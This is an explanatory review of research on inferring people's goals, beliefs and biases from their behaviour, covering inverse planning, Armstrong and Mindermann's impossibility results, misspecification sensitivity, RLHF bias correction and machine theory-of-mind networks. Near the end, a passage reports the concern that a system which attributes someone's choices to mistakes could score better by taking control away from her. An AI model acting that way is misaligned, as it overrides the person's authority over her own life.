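| Rule based on movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Without a penalty for walking, the model lost nearly all of its ability to infer beliefs. This makes sense, because the student's walk round the building is evidence of what he expects to find there only if he would rather not make the trip for nothing.

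The movement rule, however, matched the full model on beliefs. It had an advantage because the researchers fitted ten separate weights to people's ratings (48 in the experiment with hidden carts). Most of its predictions also fell into two clusters with little variation inside them. Still, its match with the full model is a good reason not to treat agreement on beliefs alone as proof that people reason by inverse planning. The full model's 0.91 for desires is also less impressive than it looks. The model captured the large differences between the seven basic types of animation, such as "checks the far spot and comes back", but within a type its predictions had almost no relationship with how people's ratings varied. Those ratings barely changed within a type, so there was little else to capture.

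A more important limitation is that both studies measured agreement with human observers. The aliens were animations, so they had no true goals to check. Baker and colleagues point out that people may expect others to be more rational than they are, in which case a model could match human judgements and share their mistakes. They also left out five of their original 78 animations because the behaviour did not make sense for a rational agent, but a robot or chatbot cannot leave out the people who behave that way.

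### People who don't plan far enough ahead

Noisy rationality allows for only one kind of mistake, in which the planner knows the value of every action but occasionally picks a worse one. People more often make mistakes because they have not thought far enough ahead.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent as imperfect in how it plans rather than in how it acts on its plans. Each time the agent plans, it gets a random search budget, which limits how many possible situations it can examine. It looks for a promising situation within that budget, carries out the partial plan that leads there, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

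To infer an agent's goal, the algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. It gives more weight to hypotheses that match the agent's latest action and can drop those that fit badly. It needs to run the planner only when one of the partial plans runs out. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning instead computes in advance what the agent should do in every situation for every possible goal.

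One test environment is a maze in which an agent has to collect one of three gems, and each key opens one door. In one example, the agent uses its only key on the first door towards the blue gem, but it needed to collect two other keys first, so it can no longer reach the gem. Some earlier methods cannot explain this behaviour because they assume that the goal is always achievable. The new model gives the blue gem the highest probability, because an agent that wanted it but had not looked far enough ahead would act this way.

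The model's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with the average judgements of eight people across ten paths, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. The standard method's correlation was 0.51, even though the researchers had given it the paths in advance to help it finish its calculations. Eight people is a very small sample, but one example makes the gap plausible. When an agent turned back to fetch another key, people switched their guess from the yellow gem to the blue one. The standard method still inferred yellow, because it treats undoing a previous step as ordinary noise.

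Limited search also greatly reduced the computing needed. In the gem maze, the new method took 3.3 seconds to start and then averaged under a second per step. The standard method, without advance access to the paths, took 55 minutes to prepare and still could not tell the goals apart. But on a problem with 20 possible cyberattacks, the new method averaged 28 seconds per step, which is far too slow for a robot in a corridor. Planning everything in advance is reasonable for small problems. On the smallest one, a taxi on a grid with 125 states, the standard method was faster and, late in the journey, more accurate (92 per cent against 67).

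Most of these tests used simulated agents, and the researchers generated the imperfect ones with the same kind of planner that the method assumes. They also tested the method on five people. After three quarters of each path, its top guess was the person's real goal 79 per cent of the time in the gem maze and 73 per cent in a task where people stacked lettered blocks to spell a word. These results are more informative than another comparison with observers, because they compare the method's guesses with people's real goals. But each task had at most five possible goals, and the method was given the full list.

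Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are interested in failed plans because a system that misreads them may give people the wrong help. A system that assumes people achieve what they want will infer that someone who keeps missing deadlines doesn't care about them. It might then help her put off her work.

### People who don't notice everything

People can also plan well using an incomplete picture of the situation. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who chooses, before setting off, which objects on the road to keep in mind. She tends to choose a small set that lets her drive well, but she may also habitually notice or ignore certain things. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for instance, might overlook ice. She then drives as well as possible, as if the objects she chose were the only ones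 there.

In the simplest example, a car on a small grid has to reach a goal while avoiding traffic cones and parked cars. Driving on either of the grid's two patches of ice carries no penalty, but the car has a 40 per cent chance of slipping sideways, possibly into an obstacle. A driver with perfect attention avoids both patches. A driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses the first patch but avoids the second, which is next to the parked cars. A driver with a strong tendency to ignore ice crosses both.

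Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the driver has seen everything, so it has to explain her route some other way, for example by inferring that she enjoys driving on ice. Banerjee and colleagues gave the method the true rewards for everything except ice, then let it add a bonus for ice and adjust how noisy and short-sighted the driver was. In a scene where the original simulated driver crossed two patches about equally often, the fitted driver mostly crossed one of them, drove more erratically and sometimes never reached the goal. The method therefore got both the motive and the driving wrong. The mistake about the motive could matter more in practice, since a car that models its driver as liking ice has no reason to warn her about it.

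Estimating attention directly worked better. Using 125 drives from each of 1,000 simulated drivers, the researchers could recover how strongly each driver tended to notice ice and cones. They had more trouble with parked cars. Hitting one has such serious consequences that even a driver inclined to ignore parked cars will usually pay attention to them, so her behaviour reveals little about that inclination. This is a problem for safety because the habits with the worst consequences are the hardest to detect from ordinary driving.

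The researchers also tried the method in a simulator with ten traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded. To avoid planning from scratch for every possible set of objects, they took one trained driving network and hid vehicles from it. Evaluating 166 such cases took an hour on a graphics processor, and estimating one driver's habits from 12 minutes of driving then took three and a half minutes on a laptop. These times are practical, but the researchers simplified the problem considerably. Each driver noticed only one other vehicle, the same one throughout a drive. The researchers also assumed that they knew the driver's rewards, and they estimated the habits only of simulated drivers built on the method's own assumptions. It is therefore unclear how well the method would work on people, who look around as they drive and may want different things.

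### Letting a language model choose the variables

In all of these models, a researcher decided in advance whether the agent could have false beliefs, intermediate stops or limited attention. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates that decision. A language model takes a story or a record of someone's behaviour, along with a question about that person's mind. It picks out the observable facts, proposes which mental variables matter and suggests a few possible values for each. It also estimates the probabilities that connect them, such as how likely an action is, given a particular goal and belief. The system then combines the estimates using Bayes' rule.

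If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM revises its model of the person. It starts with the most recent moment and tries adding one mental variable at a time, such as a goal or a belief. If that is not enough, it includes earlier moments. It scores each version by the certainty of its answer, minus a fixed penalty for each mental variable. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50:50 answer and 0.47 bits for a 90:10 answer. A variable that shifts the answer from 50:50 to 90:10 is therefore worth adding if the penalty is below 0.53.

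Zhang and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on several tests of theory of mind. The approach can handle situations that nobody modelled in advance, and a person can inspect the variables and probabilities behind an answer. However, the probabilities are a language model's estimates, whereas Baker's models calculate them from the effort each route requires. If the language model's estimates reflect a stereotype about how some people behave, Bayes' rule will carry it into the answer. The approach also takes a lot of computation. Jha and colleagues note that existing combinations of language models and inverse planning often generate thousands of tokens, or word fragments, for each prediction, which is one reason they model routines as short programs instead.

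A less obvious weakness of the scoring rule is that it gives a model a higher score for being certain, whether or not the model is right. In the tea-bag example, suppose the system is inferring what the woman wants, and its first model includes goals but no false beliefs. That model will infer with near certainty that she wants tea. Adding false beliefs would correctly lower the probability to 50 per cent, but it would also lower the score, so the system would keep the simpler model and its overconfident answer. The usual Bayesian comparison scores each model by how well it predicted what she did. It would favour the model with false beliefs, which assigned a probability of 0.18 to her reaching for the tea, compared with 0.10 under the simpler model.

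## Proofs that behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

Inverse planning has to assume a planner to infer goals from actions. In the corridor example, a step to the left was evidence that the woman wanted the kitchen only under the model's assumption that people tend to walk towards what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who assumes nothing about a person's planner can learn nothing about her goals from her actions.

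### One person, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair made up of a planner p and a reward function R. The reward function scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, a rule for what the person does in every situation. The planner therefore contains all of her rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π.

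The proofs assume the observer knows a person's entire policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so a shortage of data is not the problem.

Suppose a woman always takes cake when she can have either cake or salad. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
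| Perfectly irrational cake-hater | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Agent with no goals | 0 | 0 | Takes cake, whatever the rewards are |

The same method works for any policy, however complicated. The rational version gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The irrational version reverses the signs of both the reward function and the planner. The version without goals sets every reward to zero and uses a planner that ignores rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs of planner and reward function degenerate.

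Their first theorem is more general. For any policy π and *any* reward function R, some planner p turns R into π. The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π for every R. The woman's behaviour is therefore compatible with loving cake, loving salad, or caring only about the colour of the plates.

Other ambiguities about rewards are less serious. Multiplying all of someone's rewards by ten doesn't change what she should do. If a rational person always walks to the kitchen, an observer can find out whether she wants coffee or company by moving the coffee machine. But rearranging things won't distinguish the cake-lover from the cake-hater, because the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible arrangement.

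The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help her. Suppose the right dessert is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. A helper who orders cake loses 2 points if she hates cake, and one who orders salad loses 2 if she loves cake. Tossing a coin loses 1 point on average either way, which is half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that no strategy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible.

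Dennett's test, whether attributing goals adds predictive power, does not help either. The observer already knows the whole policy, so attributing goals cannot improve the predictions. The sensible explanation therefore fails the test along with the degenerate pairs, as Dennett's lectern does.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle does not exclude a planner that works hard to get the lowest possible reward, even though such a planner seems contrived. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

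Running the planner on the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy, so the program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. A degenerate pair adds only about a line of code to that program, such as "ignore the rewards and do this" or "score 1 for doing this and pick the highest score", so degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs. This is true even if the shortest program for the woman's behaviour works by pursuing her real goals, because a degenerate pair can include that whole program as a fixed habit.

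A reasonable pair, meaning one that fits how people would judge her, probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how much of her cake-eating is enjoyment and how much is temptation. Her policy does not contain this information. The program may also have to account for small details of human bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conjecture that reasonable pairs are more complex, but do not prove it, since nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable". They point out that people in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently and that nobody has yet found a simple rule for inferring goals from behaviour.

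Another result does not need the conjecture. If the sign of every reward in the reasonable pair is reversed, and the planner reverses the signs back before it starts, the new pair produces the same behaviour. Its program is only slightly longer, but its goals are the opposite. An observer therefore cannot use simplicity to tell a person's values from their negation, even with some other way to exclude the degenerate pairs.

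These arguments depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program for the right pair is the single character "0" and every other pair takes millions of characters. Switching from one language to another changes the length of every program by at most a fixed amount, but for some languages that amount is huge. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or turning a policy into a reward function, add at most c to the length. In any such language, the degenerate pairs are within c of the simplest. Ordinary programming languages should meet this condition with a small c. A language designed around human psychology might not, but choosing it for that reason would mean deciding in advance which explanations of people are sensible.

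Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but a combination that uses one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

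This means that what a reward-learning algorithm learns about people's goals comes partly from its designers' assumptions. Such an algorithm won't necessarily infer that people hate what they choose, because no practical algorithm searches through every possible planner.

### Biased users who look unbiased

Behaviour can be uninformative even when the observer knows nearly everything about the planner. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a user who learns from experience but perceives it inaccurately.

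The user repeatedly chooses between several options, each with a fixed chance of success that she doesn't know. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit, after slot machines. The options could be four bakeries that each sell a good cake on some days and a bad one on others. She chooses by Thompson sampling. For each bakery, she draws a random value from the range she believes possible for how often its cakes are good, then goes to the bakery with the highest value. The observer sees where she goes, but not the cakes or what she thinks of them.

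Now give her a fixed bias. She registers a good cake as good with probability u, and a bad cake as good with probability v. If a bakery's cakes are good with probability μ, she registers a good cake there with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

One of the paper's simulations uses u = 0.75 and v = 0.15:

| | Bakery A | Bakery B | Bakery C | Bakery D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a cake is good (μ) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
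| Chance that she registers it as good (ν) | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

For bakery C, the calculation is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.51.

She can be compared with an unbiased woman in another town, where the cakes really are good with probabilities 0.27, 0.45, 0.51 and 0.36. If both start with the same beliefs, they have the same chance of choosing any given bakery on the first day. They also have the same chance of registering a good cake there, so their beliefs change in the same way, and their chances of choosing each bakery match again on the second day and every later day. Any sequence of choices is therefore as likely for one woman as for the other, and no method that uses only their choices can do better than guessing which of them is biased. Classifiers that Biechy and colleagues trained on simulated choices were right about 50 per cent of the time.

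This bias does limited harm, because bakery C still seems best to her. But if u were 0.30 and v were 0.80, she would register a good cake 70 per cent of the time at A, the worst bakery, and 50 per cent of the time at C. She would mostly end up at A, and an assistant that relied on her choices would keep ordering from there.

The proof relies on the observer not knowing how good the cakes are. In the simulations, an observer who could see the real outcomes learned to tell the two users apart. Independent evidence, such as other customers' reviews, could therefore help when the quality of the cakes is a matter of fact, but less so when it depends on her own taste.

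With confirmation bias, by contrast, what she registers depends on what she already believes. The more confident she is in a bakery, the more likely she is to experience a bad cake there as a good one, so she can get stuck with a poor bakery forever. In one simulation, after 1,000 rounds, a user with this bias had lost 17 times as much from poor choices as an unbiased user. It is an open question whether an observer could detect this bias just by watching.

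However, an observer who can interfere can detect confirmation bias. Suppose he secretly spoils every cake a user gets from a bakery she trusts. An unbiased user soon goes elsewhere, while a user with strong confirmation bias keeps coming back. In simulations, if the observer also made her keep going to that bakery, he could guess correctly whether she was biased about 95 per cent of the time after 16 spoiled cakes. If he left the choice to her, it took 27 rounds.

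The same trick fails for some fixed biases. If v is zero, she never mistakes a spoiled cake for a good one, so a spoiled cake affects her exactly as it affects the unbiased woman in the other town. If v is above zero, she will sometimes make that mistake, which reveals her bias, but Biechy and colleagues do not calculate how many cakes this would take.

The users in this work are simulated, whereas real people also have habits, moods and changing goals. Spoiling 16 cakes in a row would also be an unacceptable way to treat a customer. Biechy and colleagues want to strictly ban fabricated outcomes and limit such tests to low-stakes settings where people have consented.

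### The cost of getting the planner slightly wrong

Designers have to assume some planner, and no planner they write down will match people exactly. This would be manageable if a nearly correct planner led to nearly correct goals. Two groups of researchers have studied whether it does and reached rather different conclusions.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) considers actions that can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions, the paper constructs a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the algorithm's model assumes, but whose reward function is very far from the one the algorithm infers. This person is far more likely to perform the recorded actions, matched to many decimal places, than anything close to them. Those actions are such a tiny fraction of what she could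 do that this quirk barely changes her overall behaviour, but it affects all of the data the algorithm receives.

Real people are unlikely to have quirks that match a dataset so precisely. Hong and colleagues therefore assume strong log-concavity, which roughly means that preferences don't switch back and forth as a reward increases. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead her to choose vanilla. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average error in the model of the person's behaviour, so a more accurate model guarantees a tighter limit. The assumption can fail even in simple cases. In a three-by-three grid they describe, moving up is best when a reward is low or high, but not in between.

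They also tested the idea on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Ten people played it, often crashing because they misjudged gravity, and the researchers trained a network to imitate them. An algorithm then tried to infer the pad's location from the network's play, using models of the player that ranged from a near-perfect player to the imitation network itself. The error shrank as the model became more human-like. Some of this improvement was inevitable, since the best model was identical to the simulated player, but it is more informative that the error changed without sudden jumps.

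Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object to measuring error by the distance between two sets of reward numbers. That distance can be large when every reward is doubled, although no decision changes, and it is small between two sets of tiny rewards with opposite signs, although they lead to opposite behaviour. Their measure compares how two reward functions rank all possible policies. It is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are reversed and about 0.5 if the reward functions are unrelated.

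By this measure, an algorithm cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 if it assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate, which is how much a person values future rewards compared with present ones. Suppose, for example, that the algorithm assumes a point tomorrow is worth 0.91 points today. It cannot detect a bonus of 91 points for eating cake today followed by a penalty of 100 points tomorrow, because the two cancel out. But if the woman's real figure is 0.90, the cake is worth an extra point. If the bonus and penalty were 1,000 times larger, it would be worth an extra 1,000 points, which could outweigh everything else she cares about. So the algorithm could infer a reward function that contains enormous hidden bonuses and still fits her behaviour perfectly under the wrong discount rate. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the algorithm's assumptions about how actions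 affect the environment.

A wrong beta, by contrast, does no harm in their analysis. If the algorithm assumes half the true beta, it infers rewards twice as large, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Beta strongly affected the inferred goal in the earlier corridor example because the observer saw only one or two steps and the size of the rewards was fixed. Skalse and Abate instead assume that the observer knows the whole policy and can rescale the rewards freely. Their result also requires beta to be the same in every situation.

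The two papers' results differ most clearly on the discount rate, where Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the damage from getting it wrong. The difference comes from their assumption, which they call "rather strong", that only one reward function fits the data best. This excludes the hidden bonuses. In their experiments, the unknown reward was also a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, which left no room for them. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their results, as long as the true one is still among them. They also require their guarantees to hold in the worst case, so a single strange counterexample is enough to refute one. For a designer, a small error in the planner is probably tolerable when she knows a lot about what people's goals look like, and dangerous when the reward function could be almost anything.

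In simulations of a short-sighted person, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming noisy rationality led to very poor inferences about what the person wanted. Assuming short-sightedness often led to much better inferences, even when the assumed degree was wrong.

### Predicting an agent in a new situation

An observer who knows an agent's planner and goals but not its beliefs may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much past behaviour narrows down the possibilities. They studied AI systems under assumptions that make prediction easier: the agent always takes the action it expects to work best, the observer can see how well each action worked, and the agent's beliefs about its actions are correct in the environment where it was observed.

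In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and the observer has data on how patients did under each. The system will now treat new patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the old data, 40 per cent of patients had that blood pressure anyway. Among them, treatment 1 succeeded for everyone and treatment 0 for half, so this group contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to treatment 1's advantage across all patients. The observer cannot tell from the data what the system believes would happen to the other 60 per cent if the drug changed their blood pressure. It might believe that treatment 1 would help all of them and treatment 0 none, or the reverse. The advantage it expects from treatment 1 could therefore be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Since this range includes both negative and positive values, the observer cannot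 predict which treatment the system will choose.

A range of −0.4 to 0.8 is still narrower than the −1 to 1 the observer would start with if he had no data. In other cases the whole range lies above zero, and he can rule out a decision. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range further. But if he knows only that the new environment will differ in some way, he can rule out nothing from past behaviour. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour cannot show whether an AI system believes its own decisions are unfair, meaning that a person would have done better as a member of another group.

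People are presumably harder to predict than these agents, because they make mistakes and hold false beliefs even in familiar surroundings. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the system's beliefs to be slightly wrong, the range widened to between −0.55 and 0.88.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, which define what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, but simple ones may be enough.

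Noisy rationality is already an assumption of this kind. Beta is normally zero or higher, so better actions are at least as likely as worse ones. A large negative beta would describe the perfectly irrational cake-hater, who reliably picks what she likes least. The designers of inverse planning excluded that possibility at the start, which seems entirely reasonable, but they could not have justified doing so by watching people eat cake, however many they watched.

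An earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes two ways researchers have tried to improve on noisy rationality. Some add known biases to the planner by hand, while others have an algorithm learn the planner from data. Learning the planner still requires a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one promising attempt that takes this assumption from noisy rationality, its starting point, and then adapts to a person's systematic mistakes.

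The same theorem applies when people interpret one another, yet their interpretations often agree. In a later essay, *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong gives the examples that somebody who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry with you, and that somebody who is drunk is worse at carrying out long-term plans. Most people would accept these statements, including the angry man and the drunk woman. Armstrong attributes this agreement to people using similar mental machinery to assess each other, and reusing it to assess themselves. He therefore proposes the normative assumption that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about what those preferences and that rationality are.

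This would exclude the cake-hater, since nobody who met her would describe her that way. If her friends think she eats cake out of boredom and wishes she didn't, a system could also count that as evidence. But people only partly agree. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves cite experiments in which people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People may also share the same mistakes about each other, in which case their agreement would make a system more confident without making it more accurate.

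Another option is to look at how someone decides as well as what she decides. In a poker example from the same paper, Alice has a strong hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have guessed from his confidence that he will win. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the parts of the program represent what their names suggest, and the parts of a human brain have no such labels.

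### Asking people, and deciding when to believe them

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies if a system asks the woman whether she likes cake, because answering a question is also behaviour. The perfectly irrational cake-hater would also tell people that she loves cake. To learn from her answer, the system has to assume that people usually know what they want and usually try to tell the truth about it. Asking would still often settle the matter in practice, and Biechy and colleagues see active questioning as a way to get information that choices alone do not provide.

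A more flexible assumption is that people are more reliable in some situations than in others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, applied this to a common method of training chatbots, in which people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices. The algorithm normally uses one beta for every comparison. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability D that a particular choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

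beta = logistic(k × (θ − D))

The logistic function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, θ sets the suspicion threshold, and k sets how sharply beta falls around it. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a beta of 0.95 and counts almost fully, while one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02 and hardly counts.

They tested this on a large set of questions designed to trigger biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. After training with the adjusted beta, a chatbot gave the unbiased answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent before training. With a fixed beta, the figure fell to about 1.7 per cent, whatever its value. This fits Skalse and Abate's result, since changing a constant beta only rescales the rewards.

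The method depends heavily on the language model that judges the choices. For biases that the model recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, the trained chatbot's accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed beta. For those it recognised less than 55 per cent of the time, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also tuned the method using the correct answers to the test questions, but no such answers are available for checking whether a person really wants cake. If the language model classifies choosing cake as a failure of self-control, the system will discount the woman's choices, and its designers may never notice that they have adopted this judgement.

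Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but think the method is justified where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more extreme version of the problem. Once a system attributes some of a person's behaviour to mistakes, it can often score better on her inferred goals by taking control away from her. Their framework has no term for her interest in running her own life, so someone would have to add that too.

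### Whether there are separate goals to find

All of these arguments treat a person as having one true set of goals, which her behaviour may or may not reveal. Some theories of the mind suggest that this is wrong. According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise it or act to make it come true. If the woman's brain predicts cake at four o'clock and she goes to get some, the prediction was both a belief about the afternoon and her motive for getting up. Someone who strongly expects to fail might likewise act in ways that make her fail. It would be odd to conclude that she wants to fail, but it doesn't seem right to call her behaviour a planning error either.

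A related view is that a mind has many parts that track different things, such as hunger or what colleagues think. A person's actions are then more like the result of a negotiation than the pursuit of a single goal. She might give up a free hour for £10 on Monday but refuse £30 for one on Tuesday, depending on which part had more influence. Asking her what she wants would also be less reliable than it seems, because the wording of the question could affect which part most influences her answer.

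Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem still applies to such a person: for any reward function, some planner will make it fit her behaviour. But none of these pairs of planner and reward function would be the true one, so better data or assumptions could not identify a true pair. A system designed to help her would have to choose which parts of her to favour.

How much this matters in practice is unclear. People tend to be fairly consistent within a narrow area, such as trading shares for money, and the parts of a mind presumably share many important goals, such as avoiding a painful death. A single goal and a few beliefs probably describe a person well enough to predict which end of a corridor they will walk to, but are a worse guide for a household robot deciding whether to buy more cake.

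## Two learned predictors, one with beliefs and desires and one with routines

A system that only has to predict where a person will go next can use any representation of her that predicts well, even if it doesn't capture her true goals. A neural network can learn such a representation from examples. Researchers disagree about what the representation should contain. A system from 2026 infers people's beliefs and desires from their past movements, while one from 2025 leaves out both and writes short programs that describe their routines.

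### A vector that stands for a character

Both systems are responses to *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018), which introduced ToMnet, a network trained to predict the behavior of simulated agents in small grid mazes. ToMnet compresses an agent's past episodes into a vector (a list of numbers) called the character embedding, and the agent's latest moves into a second vector. It uses both to predict the agent's next action and which object the agent will end up taking. ToMnet is trained on many agents, so it learns how agents behave in general and uses a new agent's past episodes to work out how that one differs.

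In one test, an agent had to visit a marked square before collecting its favourite object. Sometimes the objects swapped places just as the agent reached the square. If the agent could not see the swap, it headed back to where the object had been. ToMnet had access to the whole maze but still predicted that distant swaps would affect the agent's next move less than nearby ones. It learned this without a dedicated component for beliefs, even when its training included no swaps.

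When the character embedding had eight numbers, the researchers could find little structure in it until they added a penalty on how much information it carried. Two of the numbers then separated agents by type, and two more separated them by favourite object. The embedding also showed that some agents followed the wall on their left and others the wall on their right, which the researchers had not known.

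Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet to output beliefs directly, using the simulated agents' reports of their own beliefs. They warned that this method would probably not scale, partly because people reveal much less about their beliefs than the simulated agents did.

### A town where the researchers know what everyone wants

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, designed a network to have readable beliefs and desires. They tested it in a simulated town with 24 places in six categories: class, food, study, socialising, exercise and home. Each agent has fixed preferences and a list of places it thinks are open. All the places are open, but an agent may wrongly believe that up to five are closed. For each trip, the simulator picks a category according to the agent's preferences, then a place in that category that the agent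 thinks is open, then a route close to the shortest one.

The network receives the first part of the current route, ten of the agent's other trips and its five most recent ones. It infers the agent's desires from the ten trips and represents them as a probability for each of the 24 places. It infers beliefs from both the ten trips and the five recent ones. For example, a student who often went to one library but hasn't been there lately may think it is closed.

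A goal predictor then estimates where the agent is heading. It receives only the inferred desires, the inferred beliefs and a summary of the current route, so the agent's history can affect the prediction only through the inferred beliefs and desires. Doering and colleagues trained the network on 2,040 trips by 15 agents, with labels taken from the simulator's records of what each agent wanted and believed. In testing, the network received only the trips.

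The table shows how often each method's top guess was the true destination. A random guess would be right 4 per cent of the time.

| Method | Half the route, familiar agents | Half the route, new agents | 90% of the route, familiar agents | 90% of the route, new agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of past destinations | 12.3 | 15.4 | 12.3 | 15.4 |
| Network using the current route only | 28.0 | 26.5 | 51.5 | 50.6 |
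| Network using the route and past trips | 31.5 | 28.8 | 47.2 | 45.2 |
| The same, also trained on belief and desire labels | 31.5 | 27.5 | 48.8 | 46.0 |
| Network with the restricted goal predictor | 36.3 | 36.1 | 58.5 | 60.4 |
| Inverse planning | 34.8 | 40.4 | 67.7 | 71.3 |

Inverse planning had an advantage because the researchers gave it a planner that closely matched how the simulator chose routes. Among the learned methods, the restricted network did best, and its lead was larger for agents absent from its training data. The most informative comparison is with the network in the row above, which learned from the same labels but could use the raw summaries of past trips to predict the goal.

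But this lead may not be reliable. In a separate check with five training runs per network, the unrestricted network averaged 25.3 per cent and the restricted one 19.6. Doering and colleagues therefore claim only that the restricted network is competitive. They also found that removing the beliefs changed the restricted network's accuracy by less than one percentage point, whereas removing the desires made it much less accurate.

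### Editing a belief or a desire

The main reason to restrict the goal predictor is to let someone change one inferred belief or desire and see how the prediction changes. For instance, a city planner might want to know how many more people would take the subway if they thought it was safe.

Editing desires worked fairly well. Halfway through a route, the researchers replaced an agent's inferred desires with a profile containing only a different category, such as food. The predicted probability that the agent was heading to a place in that category rose by 34 percentage points on average. A more realistic profile, averaged over trips in that category, raised it by about 15 points.

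Editing beliefs had much less effect. When the researchers marked the agent's real destination as closed and the other places in its category as open, the predicted probability of that destination fell by 1.5 points for familiar agents and 2.4 for new ones. Agents in this simulator never choose a place they think is closed, so the probability should have fallen to zero. The effect was small partly because the edit leaves the route unchanged, and the agent has already walked halfway to the destination. The goal predictor may also have learned to give beliefs little weight, because the beliefs it received in training were often wrong.

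The network correctly classified 76 per cent of places as believed open or closed, but answering "open" every time would have scored about 85 per cent. This comparison is a little unfair to the network, because the researchers trained it to put more weight on finding closed places. A better measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of "closed" answers that are right with the share of closed places found. The network scored 0.39 on familiar agents, compared with about 0.24 for answering "closed" every time.

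Doering and colleagues suspected that the network had too few examples of false beliefs to learn from, so they made false beliefs more common. The network's F1 score rose to 0.52, which they interpret as support for this explanation. But always answering "closed" would now score about 0.46, so the network's lead over that trivial strategy shrank. A more basic problem is that five recent trips can have at most five destinations, so at least 19 other places are missing from them whether or not the agent thinks those places are closed. This makes the agent's beliefs hard to identify.

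In a stricter test, the researchers made the same edit in the network and in the simulated agent, then compared the network's predicted destination with the one the agent chose. The two matched in 6 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of edit and how common false beliefs were. The agent's choice was among the network's top five predictions in 33 to 47 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for five places picked at random.

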